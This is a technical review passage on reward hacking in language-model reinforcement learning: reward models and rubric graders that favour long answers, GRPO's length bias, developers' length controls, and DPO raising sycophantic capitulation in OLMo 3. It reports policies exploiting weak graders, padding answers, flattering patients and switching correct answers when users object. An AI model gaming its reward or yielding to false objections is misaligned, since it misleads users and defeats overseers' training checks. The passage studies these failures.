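Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for this exchange of length for overconfidence. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage, not the preference reward alone. With the penalty, confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

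The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points and higher confidence for only 4, so the results only partly support the name's implication that the pressure simply moved from length to confident wording. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out hedging, which reward models tend to penalize anyway, but they did not test whether this reward model scored the confident answers higher. Results also varied across the four copies, and the 95% interval for factual accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

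This run also capped responses at 256 tokens, while Yin and colleagues allowed 3,072. The lower cap left little room for a length preference to show, and may be why the average response grew by only 12 tokens without a penalty.

Sycophancy did not change significantly, though a separate analysis by Lamparth and colleagues suggested it might increase. They examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, they found that answers siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour agreement in some settings.

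The same team also applied a published length correction to five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval responses, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models then favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the second measurement is what matters for training.

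### Penalties that follow the model's habits

A fixed penalty can't respond when the model finds a new shortcut. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add penalties during training instead. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It describes each one as a criterion. A smaller model then checks every new response against the current list, and each match costs 0.5 points:

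$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,k_t(x,y)$$

Here $k_t$ is the number of active penalties that apply to the response. A penalty leaves the list when no response in a step triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks. In one, the model replies as a clinical counsellor and the reward model reflects psychologists' preferences. In the other, it writes short stories and the reward model reflects human preferences between stories.

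| Task and benchmark | Reward | Best score | Average over steps 150–200 | Reward-model score over those steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench (0–100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench (0–100) | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

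When the reward model was the only reward, its score kept rising after the benchmark score had started to fall. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies opened with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Many of the penalties are for length, such as restating the patient's words over several sentences, lecturing on why an exercise works, or padding a story. One is for something close to flattery, crediting patients with an insight or progress they have not claimed. GLM 5.2 identified that habit at step 5, so the model being trained probably had it before this training began.

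The habits also appeared in the reasoning, which the reward model does not score. In the story task, the share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. A preference reward can therefore change the reasoning even if it scores only final answers, as DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's do.

A large part of the benefit comes from avoiding the late decline. The late average with penalties is only 0.15 points higher in counselling and 1.9 points higher in stories than the best checkpoint trained on the reward model alone, compared with gaps of 0.45 and 4.8 points late in training. A developer who stopped at that checkpoint would recover well over half of the difference, but would need a trustworthy benchmark to identify it.

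Baldo and colleagues also tried repairing the counselling reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply avoided the habits they had found, then trained the counsellor again. The repair barely changed the reward model's accuracy on its test set, from 78.5% to 78.6%. The benchmark score still rose and fell, and the new run's penalties mostly described different habits. These results roughly fit Lamparth and colleagues' account of substitution.

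GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method. When Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated the same counselling conversations, the gains were at least as large, at 0.46 and 0.64 points, but no people rated the conversations.

### Long answers from rubrics

Answers can also grow longer when the reward contains no human votes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a rubric for each prompt. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the grader, which was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

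To detect exploitation, they calculated how often three stronger models all rejected credit that a response had newly earned since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, weighting each criterion by importance. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. One typical error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

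A stronger grader solved only part of the problem. Three frontier models compared the medical model trained with this grader to the original. The trained model won on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original won on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Medical answers became 2.8 times as long with the stronger grader and 4.1 times with the weaker one. In science, they became 1.6 and 2.4 times as long.

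The rubrics probably contributed to this. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for including something. If a rubric for a question about headaches gives points for mentioning dehydration, caffeine, eyesight and warning signs, a model scores higher by mentioning all four. The rubric does little to discourage irrelevant or false additions, so even a grader that applies it perfectly can encourage long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is a correlation.

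The comparison without rubrics was not neutral about length either, because the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Results on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, were more favourable. The model trained with the stronger grader improved for most of the run and kept its gain. The model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain.

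Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, reduce grading errors in a vision-language model by having a program check every criterion that can be expressed as a value. This would not correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

### From small runs to production systems

These experiments are strong evidence that the reward causes the differences between runs, because the runs differ in little else. Some effects also recur at several model sizes. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weaker grader on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongly credited criteria again rose by about 25 percentage points, so exploiting a weak grader is not limited to very small models.

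The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over to production models. Yin and colleagues' main runs start from a base model that can barely hold a conversation, whereas a production model has usually learned to write as an assistant before its preference stage. When they started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the chat run's lead over the math-verifier run on AlpacaEval was 11.8 points instead of 31.3, though its lead on Arena-Hard grew to 18.7. Production developers also often add length controls, which Yin and colleagues left out.

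Their finding that mathematics hardly depends on the grader is the least safe to generalise. Mahmoud and colleagues point to earlier work in which models made substantial gains even from spurious rewards. A short training run may mainly draw out skills the model already learned in pretraining, and almost any sensible reward might do that. Long training on hard problems has to teach the model more, and a correctness check may be much harder to replace there.

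Short runs can also end before the damage starts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on rubrics for 600 steps and had a stronger judge regrade its answers every 20 steps. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points. On medical questions, it peaked around step 240. A 200-step experiment would have shown steady improvement. Randomly leaving out about half the criteria at each step reduced the later fall in science to 16.4 points. Batch sizes and learning rates differ between systems, so these step counts can't establish whether DeepSeek-R1's 400 steps of preference rewards were safe.

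Yin and colleagues switched off extended reasoning and used single exchanges, so their results don't cover the length of reasoning traces or whether a model gives in when a user objects. Lamparth and colleagues' pushback test and Meta's rubric experiment covered sycophancy, but both used the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which is not a reasoning model.

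## What developers observed about length during training

The developers of MiniMax-M1, Nemotron 3 Nano, MAI-Thinking-1 and Rufus-Air all had to curb response length during training, so the problem also arises in large models. A biased evaluator can lengthen responses, but so can extra reasoning that improves the answer, or the arithmetic of the training algorithm by itself. These causes should produce different patterns.

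| Cause | Where the extra length should appear | Effect on an independent measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator that likes length | In text the evaluator reads, mainly in high-scoring responses | None, or harm |
| Useful extra reasoning | In the reasoning, mainly on hard problems | Improvement |
| The arithmetic of the algorithm | Mainly in low-scoring responses | None |

### A reward model that favoured long outputs

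The clearest report of an evaluator favoring longer responses comes from the Chinese company MiniMax (2025), which trained the 456-billion-parameter MiniMax-M1. Programs graded M1's answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and a generative reward model graded its responses to open-ended requests such as creative writing. The reward model scored each open-ended response −1, 0 or 1 if it was worse than, similar to or better than a reference answer the company had chosen in advance for that prompt.

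MiniMax found that its generative reward models preferred longer outputs to concise ones that might have been better, "irrespective of actual reasoning quality". It first tried to remove this bias before training M1, by giving the reward model examples with a wider range of lengths, sources and quality, adding adversarial examples, and changing the model's architecture. These measures and the accompanying offline tests often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began, probably because M1 kept producing new responses.

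MiniMax therefore monitored training for outputs that grew disproportionately long and earned higher rewards without gains in task success or depth of reasoning. Suppose M1's stories grow from 600 to 900 tokens and earn higher rewards, but do no better on a separate check. MiniMax would immediately recalibrate the reward model and continue training with the corrected version. If the stories also did better on that check, the extra length would be acceptable. The company also clipped and normalized the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores.

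This is good evidence that length bias can survive careful preparation, but weaker evidence that the remedy works, because MiniMax does not publish its metrics, its threshold for intervening or how many times it recalibrated. The procedure also needs a measure of success that does not itself favour longer responses, which is hard to find for creative writing.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model. They switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so all the growth in length was in text visible to the reward model. With ordinary GRPO, the average response doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward that shrank as responses grew longer, the average stayed at 1,178 and performance was comparable.

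### Growth in reasoning that the reward model never read

Responses grew rapidly longer during Nemotron 3 Nano's preference stage, mostly in the reasoning. The reward model's input did not include the reasoning, so NVIDIA does not regard the growth as reward hacking. The company compares it to the growth in DeepSeek-R1, which learned to use more computation on a problem to earn a higher reward. But NVIDIA adds that chat prompts, unlike mathematics and coding, don't usually require extensive reasoning, and it treated much of the growth as redundant.

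The argument rules out a direct reward for long reasoning, but not reward hacking. A model can use extra reasoning to write a better answer or to work out which answers the reward model scores highly. Baldo and colleagues found that habits encouraged by a preference reward spread into reasoning that their reward model did not score. The word "mostly" also allows for some growth in the answers, and NVIDIA chose to control their length as well.

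Its method compares each response with the others in its group. For the reasoning, let $\ell_i$ be the length of response $i$, and let $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ be the shortest and longest lengths among the $N$ responses to the prompt:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = w_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j$$

The shortest reasoning gets a $w_i$ of 1 and the longest gets 0. Subtracting the average makes the adjustments add up to zero across the group. NVIDIA does the same for the answers and adds both results to the base reward:

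$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde{w}_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde{w}_i^{\text{answer}}$$

The response with the shortest reasoning also gets a bonus of 0.5, as does the one with the shortest answer. A response gets either bonus only if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile.

The table works through four responses with invented lengths and base rewards.

| | A | B | C | D |
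|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (tokens) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Answer (tokens) | 300 | 200 | 500 | 600 |
| Base reward | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Length adjustment | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Bonus | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Final reward | 3.375 | 5.375 | 3.75 | 4.0 |
| GRPO advantage from base reward | −1.63 | +0.82 | 0 | +0.82 |
| GRPO advantage from final reward | −0.99 | +1.66 | −0.50 | −0.17 |

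A has the shortest reasoning but misses the bonus because its base reward is too low. B and D are equally good, yet training now pushes the model towards B and slightly away from D. This is intended if D's extra 3,000 tokens of reasoning were wasted, but a mistake if D needed them to be as good as B.

The adjustment depends only on relative lengths within the group. If the four answers had 201, 200, 203 and 204 tokens, the answer adjustments would be the same. The method can therefore reward differences that no reader would notice.

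NVIDIA found that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy, though it doesn't report how much of the fall was in reasoning and how much was in answers. This suggests that much of the reasoning was unnecessary, which weakens the comparison with DeepSeek-R1. The finding doesn't explain why the reasoning had grown.

### Rubrics that push length up

Microsoft AI found that the rubrics its language-model judges used tended to increase length and "style elements". A plausible cause is that rubrics mostly give credit for including things, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues explained their own runs. Microsoft AI counters the tendency partly with a reward model trained on human ratings, so human preferences help restrain a bias from machine grading, whereas the usual concern is that human preferences introduce the bias.

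The company also uses a programmatic length check. Before training, it determines the distribution of acceptable lengths for each context, and during training it penalizes responses outside a set range of that distribution. The range might be 40 to 150 tokens for a question about train times and 500 to 1,200 for a travel plan. Penalizing overly short responses as well as overly long ones prevents the model from earning reward by making every answer terse.

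According to Microsoft AI, this keeps length stable without constraining responses too much. However, responses of a stable length may still be too long or too short. The check treats a padded 145-token answer about trains the same as a concise 60-token one. If the responses that define the range were already too long, the check would preserve the excess. The company does not say how it chose those responses or where it set the limits.

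Microsoft AI's judges score the style of each response 0, 1 or 2, for major, minor or no problems. The company found that these coarse scores worked better than finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt, and were harder for the model to exploit.

Responses can get shorter during training with judges and rubrics. During Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage, which combined a rubric judge with programmatic checks, Chang and colleagues saw average response length fall from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600 while the reward rose. Many of the instructions set length limits, such as keeping each paragraph under 40 words. The reward was also pass or fail, so a response could not keep earning credit by covering more points.

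### Rufus-Air's length penalty

In Rufus-Air's final stage, Chang and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows linearly with excess length, but only from positive reward-model scores. This avoids penalizing a poor answer twice, but the threshold of zero is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every Bradley–Terry score would leave the reward model's preferences unchanged but subject many more responses to the penalty.

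The choice could matter because even the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, the source of the prompts, scored −4.23 on average. Rufus-Air's own responses probably scored higher, but the penalty did not apply to any long response that scored below zero.

The team plotted average response length alongside two reward curves, one for the training prompts and one for Arena-Hard v2 prompts, which they checked every five steps. The plots can show whether length and reward rise together, but not whether longer responses are better, because both reward curves use the same Skywork score that the model was learning to maximize. The Arena-Hard win rates are more informative because they come from a different judge, but the team published them only for the start and end of the stage.

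Some of the growth in length that the penalty was meant to reverse began during supervised fine-tuning and training on outcome rewards, before Chang and colleagues used any preference reward model. The fine-tuning examples and the training algorithm could each explain part of this early growth.

### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

The original form of GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Each token in a response of length $|y_i|$ therefore carries a weight proportional to

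$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

In the earlier example, 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Each token's weight is −0.00116 in a wrong response of 500 tokens and −0.000116 in one of 5,000, so training penalises each token in the longer response only a tenth as much. Among correct responses, training reinforces each token more in short ones. The algorithm therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

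Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and argued that it may explain part of the growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, which many people had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. When they removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, wrong responses stopped growing longer. They found the same division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO.

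The effect is often modest. *R²PO* (2026) tested a model on 100 school mathematics problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the effects of correct and wrong responses on length roughly balance in GRPO, with a net push towards longer responses when accuracy is low and shorter ones when it is high. The bias is stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Amazon used GSPO for Rufus-Air's reasoning and coding stages, so the bias may have contributed to the growth in length there.

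*RL in Name Only* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. When the researchers trained only on correct answers, length stayed roughly level. They conclude that training on wrong answers causes the growth. But the model trained only on correct answers solved 54% of the puzzles, compared with 71% for GRPO, so some of the extra length may have been useful.

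Wrong answers can also be longer because hard problems take more work. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports longer wrong answers in a model trained with GRPO's averaging, but in the *R²PO* example wrong answers were already longer before training. As a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are harder on average, which raises the average length of wrong answers even if nothing else changes.

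As MiniMax raised M1's output limit from 40,000 tokens to 80,000, wrong responses grew much faster than correct ones and often reached the limit first. The ends of long outputs then degenerated into garbled text. Dividing by each response's length cannot have been the only cause, because M1's training averaged over all the tokens in a group, not within each response. MiniMax attributes the problem to GRPO's advantage normalization combined with M1's token-level averaging, which let negative updates accumulate late in long responses. In response, MiniMax combined the two kinds of averaging, made updates smaller, and stopped any response in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, a sign of repetition.

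With a preference reward, responses that score below their group's average get negative advantages. GRPO's division by length would make these responses longer and the above-average ones shorter, so it cannot by itself explain why high-scoring answers grow. Plotting length separately for high- and low-scoring responses could therefore help developers distinguish this effect from an evaluator's preference for length.

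### When the extra reasoning helps

The best evidence that extra length helps comes from tasks with checkable answers. During Rufus-Air's coding stage, between 11% and 28% of responses hit the 64,000-token limit and were ignored in training. After Chang and colleagues doubled the limit, the reward rose from 0.34 to 0.42. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, rose from 74.5% to a peak of 75.9%. The longer limit coincided with further training, so it may not explain all of the improvement.

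M1 shows a similar pattern. The version with an 80,000-token limit scored higher than the 40,000-token version on AIME 2024 (86.0% against 83.3%) and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles (86.8% against 80.1%). Both scored 44.7% on MultiChallenge, which tests conversations over several turns. The 80,000-token version had also trained for longer and on harder problems, but the gains appeared on tasks where one would expect extra reasoning to help.

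Restricting length provides a more direct test. Li and colleagues compared ways of controlling it while training on mathematics with a verifier.

| Method | AIME 2024 score | AIME tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Fixed limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Fixed limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
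| Reward rescaled by relative length | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The fixed limits barely affected MATH500 but cost 6 to 8.5 points on the harder AIME problems. The rescaling method instead multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as a response grows relative to the group's average:

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the control. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 gains nothing by being short. This method used about a third fewer tokens on AIME than ordinary GRPO and scored slightly higher. The model therefore needed only some of the reasoning that ordinary training had produced.

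Useful reasoning can also appear under a rubric reward. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning with rubrics made both reasoning and answers much longer and raised the score on CL-bench, a test of learning from material in the prompt, from 22.8 to 24.6. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added a length penalty that began at 8,000 tokens. The score fell to 20.9, below the original 22.8, so at least some of the extra length had been helping. A different change to the reward produced longer reasoning but no improvement over the starting model. Growth in length is therefore a reason to check a model's results, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong.

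### No comparable record for sycophancy

All four developers tracked length during training and intervened to control it. None of their training accounts describes similar tracking of sycophancy.

Microsoft AI comes closest, with its style guide's rule against sycophantic introductions. But its description of these stages doesn't include how often the model agreed with false claims or how that rate changed during training. For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues created conversations in which a simulated user challenges the developer's standing instructions, and rewarded the model for keeping to them. This may teach a model to withstand pressure, but following instructions is different from maintaining a correct factual claim.

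Part of the reason is that a program can count the tokens in every response with very little compute, whereas detecting sycophancy requires knowing whether the user is right. Developers could still test each checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts with known answers, including some in which the user is right.

MiniMax's offline checks of the reward model often missed a bias towards length, which is much easier to measure than sycophancy. This suggests that testing the reward model before training would not be enough to rule out sycophancy. The lack of reported sycophancy in these training runs is therefore weak evidence that none developed.

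## Comparisons of open models after each training stage

Ai2 published the weights of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training, so researchers can test each model for sycophancy before and after its preference stage. During that stage, conversational capitulation more than doubled in OLMo 3 but fell in Tülu 3.

Both models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Comparing checkpoints shows when a behavior appeared but not why, because the prompts, the responses and the training objective all change between stages. To find the cause, researchers have to retrain the earlier checkpoint and change one factor at a time. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods.

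### Capitulation before and after DPO

The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models answered correctly at first. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 wordings, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." None of these named another answer, but six further wordings named a specific wrong one. The table shows how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

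| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B, no answer named | OLMo 3 7B, wrong answer named | Tülu 3 8B, no answer named | Tülu 3 8B, wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| After DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| After verifiable rewards | 33.0% | 94.5% | 5.3% | 65.7% |

The two models initially gave in to users at nearly the same rate, but OLMo 3's rate then rose while the other model's fell. OLMo 3's increase persisted through the verifiable-reward stage. It appeared only when the user named no alternative, because the model already gave in almost every time the user named one.

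The wording of the objection mattered a great deal. After SFT, the most effective of the 11 objections overturned 65% of OLMo 3's answers and the least effective overturned none. DPO raised the rate for the other ten but left the least effective at zero. Blank and colleagues had no neutral follow-up, such as asking for the answer again, to test whether DPO had simply made the model unstable in a second turn. But if it had, the least effective objection should have overturned some answers too.

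### OLMo 3's preference pairs

OLMo 3's preference data contain about 260,000 pairs. Delta learning, which pairs a chosen response from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, produced 125,000 of them. This is just under half, although *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes it as the majority. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from a pool generated by 23 open models. The last 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations.

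Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on each of the two large subsets separately. The GPT-judged pairs raised capitulation from 12.5% to 21.1%. The delta-learning pairs raised it to 38.1% (35% in the paper's text), more than the full mixture did.

They then swapped the labels, making Qwen3-0.6B's responses the chosen ones, and capitulation fell to 0.6%. The prompts and responses were unchanged, so the direction of the comparison must have caused the difference. But accuracy on the full question set also fell, from 56% to 39%, partly because the model often failed to give a recognisable answer. It also still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong answer, so reversing the labels is not a usable remedy.

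### Fifteen pairs of teachers

Blank and colleagues next trained 15 models on the same prompts with different pairs of teachers, the models that write the chosen and rejected responses. They predicted each student's capitulation rate from the teachers' rates, $s_C$ for the chosen teacher and $s_R$ for the rejected one, using

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

This predictor explained 76% of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table gives some of the results.

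| Chosen teacher (rate) | Rejected teacher (rate) | $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 0.5 | 13.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
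| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |

The student does not simply copy the chosen teacher. When Qwen3-4B was chosen over Qwen3-0.6B, the student gave in four times as often as Qwen3-4B. When Llama 3.1 8B was chosen over Llama 3.2 3B, the student gave in less than a third as often as Llama 3.1 8B.

The form of the predictor comes from DPO itself. The trained model $\pi_\theta$ implies a reward relative to its reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

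$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

When one model $C$ writes every chosen response and another model $R$ writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

A response earns a high reward if $C$ is much more likely than $R$ to write it, whether or not it is good. When the user objects, Qwen3-32B ($C$) drops its answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B ($R$) does so 0.6% of the time. If the student applied the rule perfectly to such a conversation, dropping the answer would earn $\ln(13.6/0.6) \approx 3.1$ and keeping it would earn $\ln(86.4/99.4) \approx -0.1$. The implied reward would therefore favour giving in, even if no pair in the data contains an objection.

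One result in the table contradicts the predictor. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, so choosing its responses should have lowered the student's rate. Instead the rate nearly doubled, and reversing the pair nearly halved it. In most of the pairs the more capable teacher also gives in more often, so it is difficult to tell whether the student learns capitulation itself or something that accompanies capability. That could be obedience, since several of the objections are also instructions, such as "Correct yourself immediately." The OLMo 2 results are evidence against the capability explanation, because the smaller model gives in more often and the student's rate was higher when that model was the chosen teacher.

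The experiments therefore establish that the choice of teachers changes capitulation. They are less conclusive about which difference between the teachers is responsible.

### How neutral-looking pairs carry the trait

Blank and colleagues searched the preference data for examples that directly teach a model to give in to the user and found none. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. In 11 of these, the user corrects a fact, and both the chosen and rejected responses comply, differing only in quality.

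Claude Sonnet 5 also scored every response for agreement with the user. About 6% of chosen responses and about 6% of rejected ones agreed with a position the user had taken. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a premise, it was chosen 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. Capitulation still rose, even though the labels favored correcting false premises, which is the opposite of the labeller bias in Shapira and colleagues' amplification theorem.

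Blank and colleagues also tried filtering the preference data. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activity when users objected, then looked for pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same way. Removing as many as 60,000 of the closest matches did not reduce capitulation either, although the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% in earlier research. They also trained on the 25,000 delta-learning pairs that seemed most likely to teach yielding. This raised capitulation by less than 3 points compared with training on a random 25,000, and did not raise it under OLMo 3's own training settings.

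The amount of data mattered more than which examples it contained. With randomly chosen delta-learning pairs, capitulation rose steadily.

| Random delta-learning pairs | Capitulation |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

This pattern suggests that each pair moves the student very slightly towards the chosen teacher and away from the rejected one. Recipes and code contain no sycophancy, but Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write them differently. The changes that make the student write more like Qwen3-32B also affect how it responds to objections. Blank and colleagues relate this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible trace of it. They do not identify the internal changes that link writing style to responses to objections.

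The contrast between chosen and rejected responses is an important part of how DPO raises capitulation. Plain fine-tuning on OLMo 3's chosen responses, without the rejected ones, raised capitulation to only 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other contrastive methods raised it to between 32% and 45%. The 45% figure is unreliable because that model failed to give a readable second answer about half the time.

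For an auditor, this is worse than the problem with teacher-written fine-tuning data, which usually lacks the rejected candidates. Here both responses are available, but reading them would not reveal the trait. Testing the two teachers for capitulation before generating any pairs would take less work and reveal more. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar capitulation rates, which may help but isn't guaranteed to. Llama 3.2 3B and 1B have nearly equal rates (26.3% and 24.2%), yet choosing the larger model's responses raised the student's rate to 21.9%.

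### Why Tülu 3 moved the other way

For Tülu 3, Ai2 also used a GPT model to choose between responses from several models, including the one being trained. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and preference prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these responses raised capitulation from 11.4% to 27.0%, whereas training on Ai2's original data had lowered it to 7.0%. Training the same checkpoint on OLMo 3's preference data raised it to 28.6%.

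This is the best available explanation for the conflict between the two models. Capitulation rose once the responses changed, so neither the Llama base model nor the prompts had protected Tülu 3. Blank and colleagues' other runs used OLMo 3's training settings, so the comparison would have been cleaner if they had also retrained on Tülu 3's original pairs. A judge with a large pool does not always prevent the problem, since OLMo 3's GPT-judged pairs also raised capitulation, though by less. Tülu 3's records do not identify which model wrote each response, so nobody can calculate its teachers' average rates.

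Yao and colleagues found the same drop in Tülu 3 using different questions. Its SFT checkpoint gave in more often than any later checkpoint, and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage.

### How firmly a model held its answer

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Their main contribution is to separate how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. For a question with the model's own answer $\hat a$ and a suggested answer $x$, they define

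$$\text{gap} = \ln p(\hat a) - \ln p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The gap before the suggestion measures firmness. The model switches to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as that gap.

Suppose the correct answer is C and the user suggests B. A base model gives C a probability of 0.60 and B 0.20, so the log-odds of C over B are $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A released model gives them 0.98 and 0.01, so its log-odds are about 4.6. If the suggestion lowers the log-odds by 2 in both models, the base model switches to B and the released model stays with C. Counting switches would make the released model look more resistant, although the suggestion shifted both models' log-odds equally.

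In the tests of prompt deference, post-training multiplied the typical gap between a model's first and second choices by roughly 2 to 20, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by only a few points. Released models therefore switched answers less often in a single turn, even though the suggestions pushed them no less. The larger gaps also make wrong answers harder to correct.

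Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Yao and colleagues varied who made the claim and how strongly, then checked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor influenced the model more than a stranger who is almost always wrong. The direction was the same in the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases, so preference training can't have created the orderings they shared.

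"Deference" may overstate what the base models do, because part of the effect is that a letter becomes more likely once it has appeared in the prompt. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In base models, an unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as this bare mention.

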